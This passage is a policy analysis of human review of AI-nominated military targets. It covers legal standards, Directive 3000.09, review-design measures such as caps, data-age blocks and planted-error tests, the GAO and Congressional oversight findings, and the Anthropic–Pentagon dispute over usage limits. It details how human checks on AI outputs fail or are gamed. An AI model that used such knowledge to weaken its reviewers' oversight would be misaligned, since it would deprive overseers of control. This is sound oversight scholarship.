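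"Informing" may be the most valuable word in the American promise because it extends the promise beyond the launch order to the warning that precedes it. If a president has six minutes and one machine-made assessment that an attack is under way, his approval offers little more protection than the commander's did on the ninety-second warehouse file. However, the promise doesn't specify how much of the warning a person must check or against what.

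### What the law asks of people who plan attacks

The law of armed conflict limits what a commander may hand over, however useful delegation would be. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The duty of precautions requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify the target, and choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm. This wording comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but accepts many of its basic rules as customary law.

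Distinction depends on whether the launchers are in the warehouse. Precautions require someone to check, if feasible, and to consider the small bomb before the large one. Software can help with both. Proportionality is harder because the commander has to compare the lives of a family next door with the military value of destroying the launchers, and there is no common unit for measuring them.

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that the proportionality assessment "cannot be reduced to mathematical calculations". The legal standard is what a reasonable military commander would decide in the circumstances, acting in good faith on the information available. Dorsey's main example of such a reduction is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike may need no higher approval. The United States and some of its allies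 have used such values.

Suppose the cut-off is five civilian deaths and the strike on the warehouse would probably kill three civilians. Three deaths may well be lawful if the launchers are about to fire at a city, but are very likely excessive if the launchers are broken and awaiting scrap. An officer who relies only on the cut-off would approve the strike in both cases, because three is below five.

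This argument is convincing against using a number as the verdict, but weaker against using numbers at all. A cut-off can sensibly settle *who* must decide, as long as that person still makes the legal judgement. Estimates that one bomb would kill three people and another nine are also useful to anyone who takes precautions seriously. Dorsey goes too far in suggesting that algorithms leave no room for uncertainty, since many produce probabilities, even if poor ones.

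Her warning about anchoring is more practical. People tend to adjust their judgement around the first number they see, so a commander who sees an estimate of three early may stay near three even after learning about a night shift. Before showing the estimate, a command could have the commander write down what destroying the launchers is worth and what civilian harm would rule out the strike.

The law requires attackers to take *feasible* precautions, meaning those that are practically possible in the circumstances, so officers short of time can plead that little was possible. Sometimes the enemy imposes the time pressure, as when a missile is approaching a ship, but a plan to hit 1,000 buildings in a day is usually the attacker's own choice. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that attackers can't use time pressure they created themselves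 as an excuse. That is an advocacy group's reading of the law, but the opposite reading would let a command escape its duties by setting a higher quota of targets.

### "Meaningful control" and "appropriate judgment"

Campaigners and many governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control" for what a person must contribute to decisions about force, though they haven't agreed on a definition. Human Rights Watch partly defines it in its 2026 briefing, which requires that a system not work at a speed or scale beyond what its users can take in, and that decisions about force be deliberate and informed.

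Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons "be designed to allow" people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2023), an American defence think tank, notes in its annotated copy that this wording hasn't changed since 2012 and has been central to the American position at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive a missed opportunity to clear up old ambiguities, and the Arms Control Association noted that it doesn't explain "appropriate levels".

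The American phrase is usefully flexible. The appropriate level of human judgment for Aegis in the open ocean differs from that for a bomb in a town, and requiring control over each shot in every case would rule out defences that save lives. But a standard this flexible needs a method for finding the right level, such as the five criteria, and the directive supplies none. The words "designed to allow" are also weak, because a weapon can allow an hour of thought while the unit using it permits ten seconds. The directive separately requires users to act with "appropriate care", which again leaves open what is appropriate.

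The wording hardly matters for headquarters software such as Maven, which the directive presumably doesn't cover because it excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". But the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that point out possible targets to an operator or prioritize selected targets. The directive may therefore cover a ranking program in a missile launcher but not the same program on a planner's laptop. Even in the launcher, the program would not need the senior review as long as the operator keeps control over which targets to select.

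That proviso assumes that the operator really has control, which is what a legislator would want to find out. A lawyer might also argue that the directive should apply to both Maven and the artillery that receives its fire orders, because together they form one weapon system, but nothing public suggests that the Pentagon reads the directive that way.

The directive has other gaps. It binds only the Defense Department, and the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic notes that it doesn't apply to the CIA, which has flown armed drones. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Most of the text covers how the Pentagon designs, tests and approves weapons. CNAS (2021) had proposed adding to it seven principles for how commanders use autonomous functions in combat.

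Anyone who relies on the 2023 text should first check that it is still in force. President Trump's June memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required a review every year after that. The deadline fell in September 2026, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", which covers who gives orders but not how well anyone checks a target. The targeting manual revised in April calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions, but Bloomberg found that it doesn't provide them.

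### A moratorium or wider use

Human Rights Watch wants states to immediately stop using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". In its 2026 briefing, it joins the campaign Stop Killer Robots in asking that the halt last until states meet several conditions. Systems that contribute to the use of force must not run on unreliable or unlawfully gathered data, and every system must be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. People must keep meaningful control, and life-and-death decisions must not become automated in practice. The briefing covers software like Maven and Lavender. It leaves weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves, such as Aegis, to a separate treaty proposal.

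The best argument for a halt is that armed forces are using these systems before knowing how often the systems fail, and so without knowing *q*. Human Rights Watch adds that data from one war may be a poor test of how a system will perform in another, and that withdrawing a bad system doesn't help the people it has already killed.

Supporters of wider use answer that delay also harms people. Dorsey is mainly concerned with the risks, but accepts that decision-support tools can sometimes help protect civilians, and cites "The Irresponsibility of Not Using AI in the Military" by Meerveld and colleagues. People working without software also make terrible mistakes. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues for human judgement, but his account begins with his Ranger platoon twenty hours into a firefight in Afghanistan, and no one should expect soldiers in that state to identify targets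 well.

The moratorium's scope depends on what "basis" means. If it covers every program that affects a target file, the moratorium would also stop software from comparing old and new satellite images, a check that might have saved the school in Minab. If it covers only programs that nominate people or buildings as targets, commands could keep tools that look for reasons not to strike. The case for the narrower version is stronger, because a false warning from such a tool usually wastes time, while a false nomination can kill people. Even the narrower version would let some threats go unnoticed, because it would end machine nominations.

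Requiring every system to be explainable could make even a narrow moratorium permanent, since engineers often can't explain why a neural network gave a particular answer. Some campaigners would welcome that. A government that wants a temporary halt could instead set a requirement that a command can meet: a measured error rate for machine nominations in the command's own operating conditions, alongside the rate for targets that people found without the software. No armed force appears to have published that second rate, so neither side can yet show whether a halt would save more civilians than it would endanger.

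## How to design a review that can stop a strike

When software nominates targets, reviewers have to find and refuse the wrong ones, and that takes time. Suppose a command keeps ten reviewers on duty day and night, and each case takes one reviewer 20 minutes. They can clear 30 cases an hour, or 720 a day. If the software nominates 1,000 targets a day, 280 are still waiting after the first day and 560 after the second.

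Reviewing 1,000 cases a day takes 13.9 reviewers per shift, so the command can add four to each shift, cut each review to 14.4 minutes, or strike fewer targets. If nobody chooses, reviews will probably get shorter anyway, because people tend to hurry when they see a queue growing. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on software built around AI agents, warns that reviews can get worse when approval requests come too often or under time pressure.

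### Tying nominations to reviewers

Under a nomination cap, the software passes files on only as fast as the reviewers on duty can handle them, and holds the rest in an order the commander has set in advance.

The cap should be lower than 720 a day, because files arrive in bursts and some take an hour. Under the standard queueing formula for random arrivals and varying review times, a file waits about four minutes on average if the ten reviewers are busy 80 percent of the time, but about 33 minutes if they are busy 95 percent of the time. A cap at 80 percent would be:

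files per hour = 0.8 × reviewers on duty × 60 / minutes per file

That gives 24 files an hour, or 576 a day. If two reviewers fall ill, the cap drops to 19 an hour.

On a day with 1,000 nominations, the cap would leave 424 to wait or lapse, and one of them may be a launcher about to fire. Without the cap, though, reviewers would rush some files, and the command wouldn't know which. Hiring helps only slowly, since a reviewer takes months to train and software can double its output overnight. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), names oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" as a concern with groups of AI agents in general.

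Staff under pressure can get round a cap without breaking it. They might put four buildings in one nomination, or change the 20 minutes in the formula to 12, which raises the cap to 40 an hour. The command could detect the first by counting approved buildings per reviewer per hour. To detect the second, it needs a dated record of every change to the settings and who made it.

### Blocking targets with old data

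Before the strike on the school in Minab, officers could set aside warnings that target records were out of date. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, reports CNN's finding that much of the intelligence behind the first targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had first updated the records for mobile and more threatening sites. That order was sensible because launchers move, but a building's use can also change, for example from a barracks to a school.

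A data-age block holds a file based on old evidence until someone has looked at newer evidence. Hospitals have tried both warnings and blocks. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* uses "soft stop" for a warning that a doctor can click past and "hard stop" for one that prevents the order. Some hard stops let the doctor continue after a required step, such as calling a specialist.

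*Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes an intensive care unit where staff often overrode warnings about duplicate orders, sometimes without reading them, probably because so many were false alarms. In another hospital system, doctors had to phone the laboratory to repeat any of more than 1,200 tests, and they called after only 3 percent of the alerts.

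Warnings can still help. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, mostly of poor quality, and 58 found that alerts improved prescribing. But blocks can cause harm. One trial in the review used a nearly hard stop to keep doctors from combining a blood thinner with a certain antibiotic. The stop delayed the antibiotic for some patients who needed it, and the researchers ended the trial early.

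A block on targets therefore needs an override that takes some effort to use. A named officer outside the strike cell could release the file after seeing newer evidence, or after writing down why the strike can't wait for it.

The age limit should run from the date of the newest image or report about the building, not from the last time someone opened the record. The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the Minab building several times without updating the database. If each review had reset the record's age, it might have looked current. The limit also has to suit the target, perhaps an hour for a launcher and a year for a building.

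Checking 1,000 fixed sites over a year, at 30 minutes each, takes about two hours every working day. If a command does this in peacetime, the block will cause almost no delay when a war starts. Otherwise, much of its target list will be blocked on the first day, and its commander will want to switch the block off.

Staff could give hundreds of records a new date without looking at anything. The log would then list one person as having checked 200 buildings in an hour. The command should also count how many files officers release without newer evidence.

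Since the strike, Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that Palantir has developed tools that recheck the intelligence and flag anything that could disqualify a target. These tools could help a lot, but a flag that officers can dismiss won't by itself stop a strike.

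### Recording a judgement before the machine's

Reviewers are harder to sway if they record their own judgment before they see the software's assessment. They first open the plain image and the original reports, without the software's label, score or estimate of civilian harm. They then record what they think the building is, who may be inside and how sure they are.

*Who Goes First?* (2022) tested the effect of making a judgment before seeing an AI's output. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's flags immediately, while eight had to make a provisional diagnosis first. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group agreed 71 percent of the time and the second group 65 percent. The second group didn't take longer than the first.

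Judging first improved accuracy only when the AI was wrong. In those cases, on the findings with the most reliable answers, people who judged first were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for the others. When the AI was right, they scored 94 percent and the others 96. At face value, judging first would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. But if approving a wrong target is ten times as bad as missing a right one, judging first is worthwhile once about 5 percent of nominations are wrong. With only 19 people, these gaps could be chance, so a command should measure the effect on its own reviewers.

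The radiologists who judged first also changed their minds in only 5 percent of the cases where they disagreed with the AI, though the AI was more accurate than they were. A command could lose much of the software's benefit if its reviewers did the same. A second reviewer should therefore see the file when the first disagrees with the software.

Having reviewers commit to a judgment before they see the AI's doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, summarises earlier experiments in which committing first reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But it also cites a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients might become violent, a task much like judging whether a man is a militant. In that study, three measures meant to force more careful thought failed to reduce the AI's influence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive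 Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reviews research in which people often found the most effective designs frustrating.

Frustrated reviewers will type "military" for every building to get to the software's answer. The command can spot this from first judgements that never vary or that take three seconds. Even when the software's label is hidden, a conscientious reviewer knows that the software put the file in the queue, which is itself a hint.

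### A second source outside the system

A reviewer who has only the software's file can't discover what the file lacks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch AI errors by reviewing outputs alone. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives a civilian example, in which a lawyer filed a document citing court cases that didn't exist. The trial court relied on them in its order, and a higher court later threw the order out. Looking up the cases in a law library would have exposed the error.

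Adding a second person isn't enough if both rely on the same record. The Conversation's *Human oversight of AI systems may not be as effective* notes that the European Union's AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm certain biometric identifications. This requirement is a useful precedent, though the Act doesn't apply to military systems.

For a building, the second source might be live drone video, a call to someone who knows the street, or a search of ordinary maps and the web. The search takes perhaps five minutes and could have found the school in Minab. A drone pass may take an hour or more and uses an aircraft that another unit needs. It makes sense to require a second source for buildings and for people the software has identified as militants, but seldom for a tank firing in an open field.

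When time is short, staff will cite whichever second source is easiest to find, such as another report of the same intercepted call. The log should therefore record where each source originally came from. Counting how often the second source contradicts the first would also help. If it never does in 500 cases, either the nominations are extremely accurate or the two sources aren't independent.

### Planting errors in daily work

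To learn how reviewers perform on an ordinary night shift, the command has to plant false files among the real ones, because exercises show what reviewers can do when they know they are being watched. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test for companies that use AI agents, measuring the share of planted flaws that both the automatic monitors and the human staff miss. It notes that nobody has yet run or published such a test of the companies' human reviewers.

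Someone could strike a planted target, so the test needs several safeguards. The reviewer's screen can show believable coordinates while the file itself contains a point in empty sea. The program that sends fire orders should reject any planted file, and a tester outside the cell should withdraw each one as soon as the reviewer decides. If a command can't show that these safeguards work, it should plant errors only in exercises.

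Planting one false file for every 50 real ones adds 2 percent to the workload. At 720 cases a day, that is about 14 files and just under five hours of reviewing, shared among everyone on duty. About 430 planted errors a month are enough to compare quiet shifts with busy ones.

Testers tend to reuse files, and reviewers soon learn to recognise them. A busy command will also be tempted to suspend the test when its reviewers are most likely to miss things. A daily count of planted files would show when testing had stopped, and a catch rate that jumps from 40 to 95 percent in a week suggests that someone has told reviewers which files are planted.

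### What to put on the screen

The evidence is discouraging for the many designers who hope a better display will make up for a short review. Explanations can increase misplaced trust, and *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display for people checking the work of an AI agent. The display listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate. In a headquarters, the harm from added confidence could outweigh the benefit of speed, since a confident reviewer is less likely to ask for another drone pass.

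The most useful display probably gives reviewers facts they can check quickly, such as the image's date, a link to the original and the number of separate sources. A paragraph of fluent reasoning takes longer to check and is easier to believe. Reviewers also learn more about uncertainty from a track record, such as "Of the last 200 nominations with this score, 30 were wrong", than from "85 percent confidence", provided investigators have established which nominations were wrong.

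The system's recorded error rate becomes outdated when the enemy changes its habits or the supplier updates the model. The command should compare the displayed rate with new investigations every month and check the log to see whether anyone still opens the original source material.

### Logging reasons and protecting refusals

Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Without good records, a command can't tell which decisions involved AI. When critics asked about civilian deaths in 2024 strikes in Iraq that reportedly involved AI, the Pentagon replied that it couldn't determine whether anyone had used it (Hehir, 2026, *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*).

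A useful log stores the software version, what was on the reviewer's screen, which originals he opened and for how long, and his first and final judgements. The software can record all of this automatically, and the log supplies most of the figures for the five-question test of whether a person still decides. The reviewer should add one sentence of reasons for approvals as well as refusals, so that approving isn't the easier choice. At 20 seconds a file, writing reasons for 720 files a day takes four hours of staff time.

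Tired reviewers paste the same sentence into every file, which is easy to detect by counting identical entries. It is worse if superiors use the log to rank reviewers by speed, because reviewers will then rush to improve their rank. The people who write their appraisals therefore shouldn't see individual review times.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) lists organisational protection among the things reviewers need to judge independently, and suggests checking afterwards whether they could change outcomes. A reviewer's refusal should stand unless a more senior officer outside the strike cell overturns it in writing and with new evidence. Someone with no quota to meet should appraise the reviewer's performance. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want one named person to be accountable for each engagement in which AI helped to generate the target. That person should be the commander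 who set the pace, because a junior reviewer who takes the blame for mistakes but can't slow the work has little protection.

A command can defeat this protection without punishing anyone, by sending a refused target to another reviewer. Suppose three reviewers would each independently refuse a doubtful target half the time. If the command can try all three until one approves, the target will be approved seven times in eight. The log should record every submission of a target and show how many resubmissions included no new evidence.

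### Practising without the system

Drills keep the option of switching the software off, and they may slow the kind of skill loss that the Polish colonoscopy study suggested.

In a drill, reviewers spend a whole shift on old files with known answers, working from the original images, maps and reports. One eight-hour drill a month takes about 5 percent of a 160-hour working month. The drill also measures how fast reviewers work without the software, which the command can use in its plans. If the ten reviewers clear only five files an hour by hand, the nomination cap has to fall to four when the software fails.

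Drills are easy to cancel because nobody notices the harm for months. Staff may also let the software sort the drill files the night before. The command should record the date of each reviewer's last drill, the number of files finished and the number of errors missed. If drill results get worse while scores with software stay high, the reviewers are losing the ability to review files without it.

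### How much speed the measures cost

A commander may object that all this gives the enemy time. Some of it does, so it helps to distinguish the steps that delay a case from work that someone can do elsewhere or earlier.

| Measure | Minutes added to a case | Other cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination cap | None for files under the cap | Some targets wait or lapse |
| Data-age block | None if the evidence is fresh, 30 or more if it isn't | Two hours of checking per working day in peacetime |
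| First judgement | Roughly none, but 20 if a second reviewer has to see the file | Reviewers may ignore good advice |
| Second source | About 5 for a search, 60 or more for a drone pass | Drones and analysts |
| Planted errors | None | 2 percent more files |
| Dates and sources on screen | None | Changes to the software |
| Log with reasons | A third of a minute | Secure storage and people to read it |
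| Protection for refusals | None unless someone refuses | Some valid targets escape |
| Drills | None | 5 percent of each reviewer's month |

Suppose every file needs a five-minute search and one in ten goes to a second reviewer. The average review grows from 20 minutes to about 27. To clear 720 files a day, including the planted ones, the command then needs 14 reviewers on duty instead of ten. If a fifth of the files also have old data that takes 30 minutes to check, it needs about 17 reviewers, and ten would clear only about 420 files a day.

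These measures slow targeting unless the command adds people, but it can accept some delay. In the hypothetical targeting cycle that software cut from 600 minutes to under 36, adding seven minutes would bring the total to under 43, still about 14 times as fast as before. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco likewise argue that when software plans ammunition deliveries, a force can use the time saved to respond sooner, or to review plans and explore other options. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, published in War on the Rocks, recommends also using the software to strengthen the review. It could, for instance, check the age of every image in seconds.

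Finding seven more trained people for every shift may be harder than paying them, given what the Pentagon already plans to spend on Maven.

Some targets, such as a launcher about to leave, can't wait for a full review. For these, a command could run a fast lane that keeps the first judgement, the log and the right to refuse, postpones the search, and requires a full review within a day of the strike. The age block should also stay, with an officer on call to release it. The fast lane needs its own cap, because people under pressure tend to treat every target as urgent. If its share of cases rises from 5 to 60 percent in a month, investigators should check a sample of those targets to find out how many were actually about to move.

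## Checks from legislatures, auditors and suppliers

If most of a command's cases start going through a fast lane, the officer who should order an investigation may be the one who sent them there. Every check that a command runs on itself has this weakness. The commander sets the nomination cap and can suspend the planted errors, while superiors ask how many targets the command has hit.

A command also learns of few of its own mistakes. Suppose it strikes 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong, but it learns of only five of the errors. It would record an error rate of 0.5 percent, when the true rate is 5 percent. Cutting the staff who look for mistakes would probably lower the recorded rate further, because fewer errors would be found.

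Outsiders don't work to the commander's deadline, but each of them sees only part of the work and can stop only part of it.

| Who checks | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testers | Errors on cases with known answers | A purchase or an update, if the rules require a pass |
| Civilian-harm staff | Single target files and reports from the ground | A strike, if the commander listens |
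| Auditors | Records and officials across a department | Nothing directly |
| Legislators | What officials tell them or hand over | Money, and practices they outlaw |
| Suppliers | Their own model, but often not its use | Sales, and tasks the model refuses |

### Testing at purchase and after updates

Software is easiest to reject before anyone depends on it. Testers can use the same kind of files as in a seeded-error test, as long as the supplier hasn't seen them. The US General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, tested several AI tools for reliability before signing multi-year contracts, according to GovWin's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request*.

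The Pentagon has been slow to set common rules for buying AI. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for these purchases (Fox News, *Defense Department needs widespread AI acquisition guidance, government report says*). In April 2026 GAO was still urging the Pentagon and three other agencies to collect lessons from their AI purchases.

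Models need repeated testing, because suppliers keep changing them and Defense Secretary Hegseth wants new ones in use within 30 days of release. After each update, testers can run the old files through the new version. The formula for sizing a seeded-error test gives about 680 files per version to tell a 10 percent error rate from a 15 percent one, or fewer if both versions process the same files. The software can probably process them in minutes. Building the set of files takes far longer, but a command can do that in advance.

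The testers should also retest the reviewers. Suppose the old version makes 100 errors in 1,000 nominations, and reviewers familiar with its typical errors catch 60 percent of them, so 40 get through. The new version makes only 80 errors, but they are of an unfamiliar kind and reviewers catch just 30 percent. The command then strikes more wrong targets, because 56 errors get through.

Replacing Claude in Maven was a large update of this sort. The Pentagon's chief information officer allowed 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Nothing published shows whether anyone tested reviewers on the replacement models' mistakes.

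### What the auditors found

On 14 October 2026 GAO reported on the Pentagon's "responsible AI" work, its programme for making AI reliable and keeping people accountable for it. As of February, the division in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan were incomplete. A council meant to share advice between parts of the department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

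GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, some of which identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three officials didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their project after deployment, and four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI. The tenets come from a 2021 memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that a memo is "not a department instruction".

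Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common these problems are. Even if GAO had drawn the ten at random, finding a problem in three of them would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. Some projects were at an early stage, so "don't know" may mean that nobody had decided yet. The vacancies are firmer evidence, but only about the office's capacity for oversight. Three people can't follow 300 projects closely, but ten probably couldn't either, and a fully staffed office might still approve bad software.

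GAO's published findings cover posts, plans and meetings, but not how long reviewers spend on a file or how many planted errors they catch. GAO could request those figures in a later audit, but it would also have to work faster. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* traces the review to a Senate request attached to the defence bill for fiscal 2025. The staffing figure was eight months old when GAO published it, which is long enough for a supplier to replace its model several times.

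The Pentagon agreed to both of GAO's recommendations, to staff the division and to give the council a charter. GAO can't force the Pentagon to carry them out, and has asked Congress to consider ordering action on two older recommendations that remain open.

### The civilian-harm offices

Staff who investigate civilian harm can examine a single building, which GAO's survey didn't do. They can object to a target before a strike and afterwards tell the command which record was wrong. Cuts left Central Command with one such person instead of ten, which removed a check on strikes and much of the command's means of learning its own error rate.

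In September Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth that ties the cuts to the school strike in Minab. The resolution, quoted in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026), accuses Hegseth of dismantling the offices, seeking to repeal civilian-protection requirements that Congress had imposed, and removing the most senior military lawyers.

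In October, Central Command held a symposium on reducing civilian harm, with foreign allies attending. The symposium may produce good ideas, but an office still needs people to check target files. A legislature that wants to protect such an office should set a minimum number of staff in law and give them a legal right to see the files, since a department can remove an office's staff without abolishing it.

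### What Congress can compel

Congress can question officials, withhold money and change the law. Witnesses at the September 2026 hearing questioned whether human approval is enough. A hearing can make officials answer in public, but they can easily answer that "a human always decides." Members would learn more by asking for the median review time, the override rate and the results of the last seeded-error test.

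Members of Congress have had little success obtaining the Pentagon's Minab report. In June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed over its investigation (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings again in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

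The House's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. Representative Sara Jacobs introduced the provision, and Senate language would also cover other civilian-harm investigations, according to The Straits Times. The Pentagon says the investigation is continuing, so the House bill's 30 days haven't begun, and it could delay them by leaving the report unfinished. A deadline counted from the date of the strike would be harder to evade. Giving the report to the committee also doesn't guarantee that the public will see it.

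The same bill would set up a programme to identify, track and fix AI incidents across the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The programme's value will depend on what counts as an incident. If a command must first conclude that AI caused a mistake, it could classify the Minab strike as a database error and report nothing. A better rule would cover every wrong strike in which AI was used at any point on the target file, whatever the cause. The House committee's version also contained a framework for deploying new models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*, so the number of incidents may grow.

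None of this was law by late November. The House passed its bill on 22 July, but a Senate vote to begin debate had failed on 14 July. Democrats objected to the bill's cost and to Trump's military actions involving Iran. Congress returned from the November elections with little time to agree on a final text, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Senator Tim Kaine expects the bill and the defence budget to be settled together, Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports. Democrats will lead both chambers in the new Congress and have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon.

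### Anthropic's two limits

Suppliers can also refuse. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of what happened when one refused, drawing on both sides' emails and filings.

Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a similar clause.

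Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limit on lethal autonomous warfare by saying Claude wasn't reliable enough for it, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes possible monitoring that existing law wasn't written to address. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

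At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk if it didn't agree by 5:00 p.m. on 27 February. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, and on 3 March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

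The two laws led to two court cases with different results. On 27 August Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and denied it due process. She also held that the first law didn't cover the company's conduct. She noted that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier but could not impose those wider penalties.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On his reading, training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, even if the intentions are good. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't reach "a contractor's honest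 and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The two courts also used the evidence differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. This appears to be the episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that Lin discusses. She points out that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Steptoe adds that the government had evidence that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation, although Amodei had said publicly that the company never objected to particular operations.

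The Pentagon may currently remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in defence work. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely.

Other laboratories were more accommodating. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI says the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That limit changes whenever the policy does, and Trump has since ordered an update of the policy, Directive 3000.09. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers never raised its concerns, but the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's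 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity.

### Should a company's terms limit a war?

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that backed the government in court, argues against supplier checks. It says decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier that can withhold or alter important technology creates a danger even if it means no harm. It warns that soldiers may die if a model refuses a request in the middle of a battle, and objects that the engineers who trained the model are unelected.

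That objection is strong against a company's views on policy but weaker against its warnings about reliability. A manufacturer can warn that its missile fails in extreme cold without claiming the right to decide whether the military fights in winter. Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons was partly a warning about reliability, and the Pentagon could have answered it with test results. Anthropic's position on surveillance was mainly a judgement about what the law ought to forbid, which is for legislators to decide.

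Hegseth, rather than Congress, imposed the "any lawful use" clause, which he did by memo. The clause restrains a command only where a law already applies, and Congress has passed no general rule on how long an officer must review a target nominated by a machine. Until it does, a supplier's refusal may be the only outside limit on some uses, and that limit is weak if a competitor accepts the work.

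Anthropic's terms would have done little about de facto delegation. They didn't stop Central Command from using Claude to help find targets in Iran, and an officer's ten-second approval of such a target probably wouldn't count as "autonomous" warfare. Anthropic also couldn't have known about such delegation, since Lin found that the limits were purely contractual and that the company couldn't directly see how the military used its model. The military version of Claude does record a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores. An inspector with the right clearance might be able to, which would make the supplier's monitoring useful without giving the supplier a veto.

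### Britain's directive

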